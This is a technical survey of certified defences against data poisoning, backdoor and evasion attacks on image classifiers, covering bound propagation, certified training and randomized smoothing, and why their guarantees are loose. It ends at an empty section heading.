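# Certified defences against data poisoning and against evasion: loose bounds and limited transfer

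## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A certified defence is a method of training or running a machine-learning model, with a mathematical proof that a particular prediction will stay the same whatever an attacker does within a stated limit. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes. An attacker can interfere with the input the model receives in use or with the data it learned from, and researchers have built proofs for both cases. Both kinds of proof usually guarantee much less than the model can withstand, and both are hard to transfer to another dataset or network.

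### Three attacks, and the trouble with testing

An evasion attack alters an input at test time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard case, in which an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly and makes the network misclassify it by computing a change too slight for a human viewer to notice.

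A poisoning attack alters the training data. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, found a small attack on a collection of 1,404 handwritten digits. If an attacker relabels two training images of a "0" as "4", a linear classifier (one that compares a weighted sum of the input's features with a threshold) can fit the altered data and misclassify a separate test image of a "0" as a "4". Poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them.

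A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack that uses a trigger, a pattern the attacker later adds to test inputs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view and otherwise works normally.

Many published defences against evasion withstood the attacks their inventors tried, then fell to stronger ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a test can show only that one specific attack failed. The problem is worse for poisoning, because an attacker who can write arbitrary training examples has a nearly limitless choice of them. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, argued that a defence's success against a known set of attacks is therefore little evidence that it will withstand the next one. A proof that covers every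 attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of, would end this cycle of defences being published and then broken.

### One definition for both certificates

Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Cinà and colleagues describe attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. Most certificates assume the attacker has full knowledge and restrict only the capability, so the threat model is in effect the set of all changes the attacker may make. For evasion, this set often contains every change that keeps the image within some distance of the original. A common choice is the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

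For poisoning, the set contains altered training sets. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions and deletions, so altering an existing example counts as two changes, one to delete the original and one to insert the new version. A guarantee of 10 changes thus covers only 5 altered examples. Other threat models allow only label flips, or small changes to the features of a limited number of examples.

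Write $A(S)$ for the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from training set $S$, and $A(S)(x)$ for its prediction on input $x$. An evasion certificate is then a proof that

$$A(S)(x') = A(S)(x) \quad \text{for every allowed test input } x',$$

and a poisoning certificate is a proof that

$$A(S')(x) = A(S)(x) \quad \text{for every allowed training set } S'.$$

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers poisoning and evasion with one definition by treating the training set and test input $(S, x)$ as a single input. The definition sets four limits on the attacker: how many training examples they can alter, how far they can move the features of each, how far they can move its label, and how far they can move the test input. Setting the first limit to zero reduces the definition to evasion, and setting the last to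 zero reduces it to poisoning. A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input.

The two formulas look alike, but robustness to poisoning is much harder to certify, because changing $S$ can shift every parameter and, through them, every later prediction, whereas changing $x$ leaves the model unchanged. The poisoning formula also assumes that the same data always yield the same model, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the training examples and fixing the random seeds. In other methods, the certificate holds only for one starting point and one order of the data.

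### Radius, accuracy, median

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest attack size that its certificate covers, measured as a distance for evasion and as a number of examples or labels for poisoning. A certificate guarantees that attacks up to that size won't change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a radius of at least 5, its certified accuracy at radius 5 is 60%.

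Median certified robustness summarises the whole curve in one number, the attack size up to which half of the test inputs have a certificate. Levine and Feizi reached a median of 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They count all test inputs, and a misclassified input never counts as certified. One of their models for CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, classified only 44.52% of clean images correctly, so it has no median. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, enter minus infinity in such cases. Two medians are comparable only if both use the same convention, because a median over only the correctly classified inputs would be higher. In the example of 100 images, it would fall at about the 45th largest radius among the correct ones instead of the 50th.

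Certified accuracy under poisoning is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A real attacker poisons the data once, and the same training set is used for every test input. Accuracy under any single attack of the certified size can therefore be higher than the certified figure, even if every individual certificate is tight.

### Between the certificate and the attack

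Take a made-up prediction. A certificate proves that it survives any 5 poisoned training examples, and somebody then finds 20 examples that change it. The true robustness, meaning the largest number of poisoned examples that the prediction withstands however the attacker chooses them, is at least 5 and at most 19. Nothing in these two results locates it within that range. The certificate may be loose, or the attack may be clumsy. A better certificate would raise the lower end and a better attack would lower the upper end, and only when the two meet does anyone know the answer. (Some authors count the smallest number of changes that breaks the prediction, which is one more; the range is then 6 to 20.)

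Gupta and colleagues used real data to compute lower and upper bounds on the number of label flips needed to give a chosen test point a chosen label. For the lower bound, they split the training set into pieces, found the exact minimum number of flips for each piece, and added these minimums. Any set of flips that works for the whole dataset must also work within each piece, so the sum cannot exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, trained a classifier on the enlarged dataset, and counted the original points it misclassified. Flipping those points' labels produces a dataset that the classifier fits.

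| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound (flips) | Average upper bound (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover or shirt) | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,389.91 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

These gaps are very large, and the averages overstate the typical lower bound. On the census data, the lower bound was zero for the median test point and above 500 for only 5% of points. The upper bounds also apply only to the quantity they were defined for. Gupta and colleagues ask whether *some* linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the attacker's answer. When they retrained on the altered digits, the classifier gave that answer with an average likelihood of only 0.17, so a particular training procedure may withstand more flips than the table suggests. The attack and the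 certificate bracket a model's true robustness only if they concern the same model and the same threat model.

Closing the gap takes a lot of computation. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the exact number of flips lies below a given threshold is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so a fast general method is unlikely. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap on a small scale by writing the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any limit it proves on the damage is a certificate, so the worst case lies between the two. With a linear model and 100 synthetic training points, the two matched within the one-hour limit only for attacks that flipped fewer than six labels. For larger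 attacks, the solver still returned a valid certificate, but a gap remained.

### Sound, exact, tight

Papers praise bounds in three ways that are easy to run together.

A certificate is *sound* if it never claims more robustness than the model has. It must be sound to guarantee anything, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that certifies nothing is sound. Some certificates rely on random sampling and are sound only with a stated high probability.

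A certificate is *exact* if it equals the model's true robustness. In the verification literature, a method is complete if it confirms robustness wherever it exists, so an exact method is both sound and complete. A sound but incomplete method may fail to certify a prediction that no allowed attack can change, so this failure is no evidence that an attack exists.

A bound is often called *tight* if nobody could prove a larger one from the same information. A tight bound can still be far below the true robustness. Suppose that the made-up prediction above flips when the margin between the winning class and the runner-up reaches zero. The certifier knows only that this margin is 3 points and that a poisoned example can shift it by at most 0.5. Five examples shift it by at most 2.5, so the prediction survives. Six could shift it by 3, and some model that matches both facts would flip, so the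 certificate of 5 is tight. Now suppose that in the actual model the most damaging example shifts the margin by only 0.15. Then the attacker needs 20 examples, and the true robustness is 19. The difference between 19 and 5 is the certificate's slack, which the certifier can reduce only by learning more about the model.

The best-known tightness theorem in the field, by Cohen and colleagues, concerns randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Their certificate uses only bounds on how often the underlying classifier returns each class on those copies. They prove that these bounds cannot guarantee a larger $\ell_2$ radius, because for any change beyond the radius, there is a classifier that satisfies the bounds and whose vote changes. That worst-case classifier is linear, and the certificate is exact for linear classifiers. A deep network can produce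 the same vote shares with different class boundaries, and the theorem does not limit how far its robustness extends beyond the certified radius.

Whether a certificate is tight depends on what information it uses about the model. A black-box certificate uses only the model's outputs, so it has to allow for the worst model that could have produced them. A white-box certificate also uses the weights, the structure or the training procedure, which lets it rule out some of those models, but it usually requires more computation and applies to a narrower range of models.

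### A guarantee on the average

All of these definitions concern single predictions. In early work, Steinhardt and colleagues instead used "certified" to mean an upper bound on the average loss over the test distribution (the loss measures how badly a model errs). The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean ones. The defender then deletes outliers, keeping only points inside a feasible set $F$, and trains a model on the points that remain.

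Their argument runs in a few steps. The average loss on the clean training data stands in for the test loss. Adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase the total, because losses are never negative. The defender picks the model that minimises this total, so the total cannot exceed the value that any other model $\theta$ would give. And against a fixed $\theta$, the attacker's best move is to pile all the poison onto the single worst point that passes the filter. Hence, for every $\theta$, the quantity

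$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

is an approximate upper bound on the damage, where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. An algorithm lowers $U$ step by step, and the worst points that it meets on the way form a candidate attack. The roles of the bounds are reversed here, since the quantity is a loss: the certificate sits above the worst case and the attack below it.

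The word "approximate" reflects two assumptions, that training loss is close to test loss and that the outlier filter does not remove clean points that matter to the model. The method also needs a convex loss, so that an attacker cannot trap training in a poor local minimum, and this excludes ordinary deep networks. It has to run on the clean data, which a defender who fears poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for assessing defences at the design stage.

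Levine and Feizi call this guarantee distributional, as opposed to pointwise, because it holds on average for test data that resemble the clean training data and does not protect any particular input. If a loan applicant poisons a bank's data to get one application approved, the average barely changes. A pointwise certificate for the prediction on that application would cover this attack, and it requires no assumption about where test inputs come from.

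The average bound does give a quick indication of how exposed a dataset is. With a filter that knows the true centre of each class, Steinhardt and colleagues certified test errors of at most 7% for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even after an attacker adds 30% poison. None of the attacks they tried pushed either error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, which have far more features, many of them irrelevant, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. Real defenders don't know the true centres, though, and when the filter estimates them from the poisoned data, the attacker can shift the estimates. At 30% poison, the error on the digits then rises to 40%.

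## Why do bounds computed layer by layer overestimate the attacker?

An evasion attacker targets a network that has already been trained, so a certifier who has its weights can compute its output for any given input. There are far too many allowed inputs to check one at a time, but bound propagation, the most direct white-box method, handles them all at once. It starts from the set of inputs the attacker may submit and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can produce for that set. This makes the certificate sound, but the ranges are usually too wide because they include combinations of values that no single input can produce, so the certifier defends against a stronger attacker than the real one.

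### Intervals

A simple feed-forward network alternates linear layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, $z = Wx + b$, and a ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero. Work on bound propagation usually assumes an $\ell_\infty$ limit, under which the attacker may change each pixel value independently by up to $\epsilon$. For example, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a change of up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. The allowed inputs form a box, with a lower end $\underline{x}$ and an upper end $\overline{x}$ for each value.

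Interval bound propagation, or IBP, carries such a box through the network. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, who verify a decoder for images sent by radio, write the rule for a linear layer as

$$\underline{z} = W^+\underline{x} + W^-\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W^+\overline{x} + W^-\underline{x} + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The split is necessary because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest contribution. ReLU never decreases, so the range after it runs from $\max(0, \underline{z})$ to $\max(0, \overline{z})$. After the last layer, the certifier bounds the margins, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class. If the lower bound on every margin is positive, no input in the box can change the prediction.

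Slack appears even in a network with one input and two neurons. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

This function equals $|x|$, so its true maximum is 1. The first layer outputs $x$ and $-x$, which both range from $-1$ to 1. ReLU turns both ranges into $[0, 1]$, and adding them gives $[0, 2]$. But a sum of 2 would require $x = 1$ in the first term and $x = -1$ in the second. IBP stores one range per neuron and nothing about how the neurons move together, so it cannot exclude this case. In a deeper network the error recurs at every layer, each time starting from ranges that are already too wide, and Le and colleagues note that the final bounds often become vacuous. (The same arithmetic works when the uncertain quantities are a network's parameters during training, which makes it useful against poisoning too.)

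### Lines instead of intervals

A tighter method bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and keeps those lines as functions of the input. Suppose that a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, ReLU is itself a straight line over that range and the bound loses nothing. If $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

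The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. These bounds add up to 1, the true maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The $x$ terms cancel only because both bounds use the same $x$.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, applies the idea to whole networks by working backwards. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which begins with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the linear layer underneath and repeats both steps until only pixels remain. The result is a linear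 function of the pixels, and its minimum over a box has a simple formula. The method works for any operation that has linear bounds, but someone has to derive those bounds for each new type of layer.

One such backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. The tightest way to obtain these bounds is to run the same procedure for each hidden neuron, so the total computation grows quickly with depth and width.

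The tightness of the bound depends on the lower slope $\alpha$. A lower bound on $f$ is $\alpha_1 x - \alpha_2 x$. With equal slopes this is zero, the true minimum. With slopes of 1 and 0 it is $x$, which falls to $-1$, a worse bound than the zero that plain intervals give. α-CROWN therefore adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Every choice of slopes is sound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) measured the effect on small networks with a single input. CROWN's output range was 13% wider than the range found by sampling at four layers, and 26% wider at eight. α-CROWN's range was 0.2% wider at both depths, but at eight layers α-CROWN took 4.3 seconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for CROWN. α-CROWN's bounds are much looser on image classifiers,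 which have thousands of inputs.

### What one neuron at a time cannot show

Better slopes can tighten the bounds only so much. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method relaxing each ReLU separately could give for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even these optimal bounds did little to close the gap between existing verifiers and the strongest attacks. They called this a barrier because a faster or cleverer solver for the same relaxation would not improve on these bounds.

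A network with two inputs, both between $-1$ and 1, shows the cause:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Its true maximum is 2. Each sum lies between $-2$ and 2, so intervals give 4, while the upper lines give $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. No other upper line for either neuron would lower this bound, because at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where both sums equal 1, the relaxation's constraints on each neuron allow a value of 1.5. The only missing constraint is that the two neurons cannot both exceed their true value of 1 there.

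Branch and bound gets past the barrier by dividing the problem into cases. If the certifier treats the positive and negative cases of both sums separately, every ReLU becomes exactly linear, and the largest value over the four cases is 2. Splitting on the first sum alone leaves the bound at 3. Each further split can double the number of cases, which is why the method can take so much computation. β-CROWN builds the conditions of each case into the linear bounds through extra multipliers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many cases in parallel. Li and colleagues also describe splitting the input box, which helps because lines fit a ReLU better over a smaller range. Halving the range of $x_2$ lowers the bound on $g$ from 3 to about 2.67.

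Branch and bound is exact if given unlimited time. In practice, researchers set a time limit for each image and count any image left unfinished as uncertified. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying one set of CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which networks were best. Most of the 1,311 hours had gone to images for which a longer search hardly helped.

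The other way past the barrier is to add constraints that tie neurons together. For $g$, the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2 on every allowed input, and adding this constraint closes the gap without any splitting. Useful constraints are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons because they are few, and each one makes the optimisation larger. BICCOS, a verifier from 2024, derives them during branch and bound. In tests reported in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN. However, those tests used $\ell_2$ attacks, and both tools were built mainly for $\ell_\infty$.

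### Round sets in square boxes

In the $\ell_2$ case, the shape of the attacker's set adds a further error. An $\ell_2$ limit allows a ball of inputs around the original, and a box that contains a ball in $n$ dimensions has corners $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Chiu and colleagues describe α-CROWN's lines as exactly tight for a single layer over a given box, but even these lines must hold at those corners, because the box does not record which of its points lie inside the ball.

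An earlier method, SDP-CROWN (2025), adds an ellipsoid to the box. It computes its bounds by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can describe round sets. To stay fast, it uses only ellipsoids whose axes line up with the individual neurons, but a linear layer generally tilts them. If a layer turns a circle into an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, tilted at 45 degrees, SDP-CROWN encloses the ellipse in a circle that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The error stays small in networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves), but it can be very large in other networks.

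Affine-image propagation keeps the tilted shape. Chiu and colleagues describe the possible sums as the exact image of the previous ellipsoid under $Wx + b$, so the first linear layer adds no error in the shape. Computing the best bounds over this set would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so they replace its central condition with a stricter one that needs only weighted row sums of a matrix. The resulting bound is still sound but somewhat looser. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so a GPU can compute the row sums quickly. Chiu and colleagues also let the optimiser choose the slopes of the lines freely, whereas SDP-CROWN uses the slopes that α-CROWN allows.

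The table gives the percentage of images certified on three networks without Lipschitz training. The last column gives the percentage that survived an attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage that any sound method can certify.

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branch and bound | Survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
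| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

Across five such networks, the new method without branch and bound certified 17 to 57.5 points more than the best earlier verifier. The weights did not change, so the whole gain came from removing slack in the older certificates. On the CIFAR-10 networks with Lipschitz training, where SDP-CROWN already did well, the new method with branch and bound brought certified accuracy within 2 points of the accuracy under attack. However, both the networks and the radii are small.

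### Training a network that intervals can bound

A designer can also change the network instead of the verifier. Adversarial training, the usual empirical defence, runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the result. The trained networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can barely certify them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255. It classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500.

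Certified training puts the bound into the training loss. The ideal loss for an image would be the worst one over all allowed changes, which is too expensive to compute. An attack gives a value below it, because the attack may miss the worst input. IBP gives a value above it, because its ranges are too wide:

$$\ell_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x'} \ell(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \ell_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Adversarial training minimises the left side and certified training the right. A network that keeps $\ell_{\text{IBP}}$ low has margins that intervals can prove.

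Training can achieve this because slack depends on both the function and how the network computes it. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of $1 - |x - 1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a network computes it as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$, combining the ranges of the two terms gives $[-2, 2]$. If it computes it as $\min(x, 1) - \max(x-1, 0)$, the result is $[-1, 1]$, with much less excess. Certified training pushes the weights towards computations of the second kind. It also pushes them towards simpler functions, because a function that varies little is easy to bound, and this lowers accuracy on clean images.

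Networks trained on linear relaxations often certified fewer images than networks trained on plain intervals, even though intervals give the loosest bounds and tighter bounds would be expected to make a better training loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues named this puzzle in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). De Palma attributes the advantage of intervals to their relative smoothness and continuity. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights and relies on the loss changing gradually in response, but with some tighter relaxations the loss jumps.

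A neuron's lower bound can jump under a common rule that sets the lower slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. For a neuron with range $[-1.01, 1]$, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to $[-0.99, 1]$, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to $-0.99$. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

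Interval bounds work better in training because their loss is easier to optimise, not because they are loose. Tighter relaxations allow the network to represent more functions, so recent work tries to smooth the loss enough to train with them too. After training, the weights are fixed, so verifiers use the tightest bounds that are feasible to compute.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Pure IBP training optimises against an attacker who is too strong, and adversarial training against one who may be too weak. Current methods aim between the two. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the losses,

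$$(1 - w)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + w\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

CC-IBP instead averages the margins under attack with their interval bounds and computes a single loss from the result. SABR first runs an attack, then propagates intervals from a small box around the input it found, inside the full box of allowed changes. All three methods can move gradually from adversarial training to full IBP, and De Palma reports that this flexibility was crucial for good results. The mixed losses are not sound bounds on the worst case, but the certificates are still sound because they come from branch and bound after training.

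These networks still classify clean images less accurately than adversarially trained ones. De Palma's remedy is distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture but has had only adversarial training. The student minimises its usual certified loss plus a penalty for the distance between its features (the activations just before the last layer) and the teacher's. The certified loss covers a range of possible inputs, so the penalty does too. It mixes the student's features under attack with interval bounds on them, using the same weight as the loss, and takes the larger of the resulting distances to the teacher's features on the clean image.

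The results below are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Every network is a CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is the field's standard test case, and each figure is an average over four or six training runs.

| Size of change | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
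| 2/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP with distillation | 81.69 | 70.51 | 64.09 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.34 | 36.03 | 35.16 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |

Distillation improves all three measures for CC-IBP at 2/255. At 8/255 it adds about one percentage point of clean accuracy, and the differences in certified accuracy are within the margin of error. De Palma attributes the weaker effect to the larger gap between teacher and student. At 2/255 the teacher classifies 88.23% of clean images correctly and one of its students 81.55%. At 8/255 the figures are 78.16% and 55.13%, so a student that has to remain certifiable can imitate much less of the teacher's behaviour. The teacher also has to be robust, since teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results.

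At 8/255, the distilled networks are 23 points less accurate on clean images than their teacher, which shows how much accuracy certified training gives up. The teacher resists AutoAttack on 41.62% of images, but none of the first 500 could be certified. For the distilled networks, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are less than 1.5 points apart, so the verifier leaves very few robust images uncertified. De Palma describes these networks as the new state of the art among ReLU networks, but notes that designs with a built-in Lipschitz limit still do better at 8/255.

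### How much of the progress is tuning?

Kaulen and colleagues doubt that comparisons of this kind show which method is better. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one configuration per method. A new method can look better because its inventors chose a different trade-off or searched harder for good settings. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead, meaning all the configurations where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. For each method, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials, varying the size of the changes used in training, the length of the warm-up phase, and ordinary settings such as the learning rate.

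For nearly every published result they checked, one of their own configurations had both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning SABR raised each by more than a point over earlier results. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that uses linear bounds for the output and intervals for the hidden layers, gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy.

Distillation raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and its certified accuracy by 0.9, about as much as SABR gained from tuning alone. De Palma's repeated runs make it unlikely that the improvement is due to luck. It is still unknown whether the improvement would hold against a thoroughly tuned baseline, because Kaulen and colleagues did not include distillation in their comparison.

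They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, which inflates the final scores. They did the same in their main experiments to keep the comparison fair, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse everywhere. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but a designer who applies these methods to new data should expect worse results than the published ones.

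At 8/255, the careful tuning mostly removed the differences between methods. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has made only marginal progress at this attack size since researchers first trained networks with intervals.

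## Why does randomized smoothing certify less than the true radius?

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Unlike bound propagation, it doesn't need the network's weights or a set of linear bounds for every type of layer, so it works for networks of any size and design. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which outputs the result of the vote, and not to the network itself, called the base classifier. In this section, the true radius is therefore the distance an attacker must move an input to change the result of the vote.

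The certified radius is usually smaller than the true radius because it is computed from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, using only the network's predictions on them. If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, the per-pixel change covered by a given $\ell_2$ radius also shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

### From votes to a radius

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has one main setting, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise. To certify an input $x$, the certifier does the following:

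1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every value of $x$ and classify the result. Repeat this for a small number of copies, often 20 to 100, and note the most common class, $A$.
2. Classify a much larger number $n$ of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for $A$. The copies have to be fresh because $A$ won the first round, so its share there is probably too high.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on $p$, the probability that the network returns $A$ on a noisy copy. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the smallest $p$ that would still produce at least this many votes with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
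4. If $\underline{p}$ is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return $A$ with the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lower bound of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. For any given input, the probability that sampling error makes the radius too large is at most $\alpha$.

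The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but more noise hides more of the image and lowers $p$. Designers therefore usually train the base classifier on noisy images. (Adding noise to the training set as a defence against poisoning is a different technique.) In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 certified 63.4% of images at radius zero if the network had trained with noise and 8.4% if it hadn't. The second figure is low because the right class fails to win a clear majority of the noisy votes on most images, which is a fault of the smoothed classifier and not a sign of a loose certificate.

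### The most fragile classifier with the same votes

Class $A$ occupies some region of the input space, and noise centred on $x$ lands in that region with probability $p$. Suppose for now that $p$ is known exactly. The attacker moves the centre of the noise to $x + \delta$. The certificate doesn't use the region's shape, so it has to hold for the shape that loses the most probability when the centre moves.

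The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies that shape. Moving the centre multiplies the probability density at each point $z$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \delta, z - x\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. The worst region for $A$ consists of the points where this factor is smallest, meaning those furthest back along that direction. This region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For the half-space to have probability $p$, its boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the probability of $A$ is

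$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which falls to one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other region with the same $p$ leaves $A$ with at least as much probability, so the radius is sound for every network.

The certificate is exact for linear classifiers because, if the boundary lies at distance $m$ from $x$, then $p = \Phi(m/\sigma)$ and the formula returns $m$.

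For other shapes the formula can be far too low. Suppose class $A$ fills a ball around a CIFAR-10 image and wins 90% of the votes. The formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$. But in 3,072 dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any direction the attacker picks, so moving the input a distance $t$ from the middle of the ball raises a typical noisy copy's squared distance from the middle by only about $t^2$. For $A$ to win 90% of the votes, the squared radius of the ball must exceed the typical squared length of the noise by about $100\sigma^2$. The winning class therefore changes only when $t$ reaches about $10\sigma$, nearly eight times the certified radius. A real network's classes don't form neat balls, but we can't tell a ball from a half-space using only the vote share at $x$.

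### What a finite sample costs

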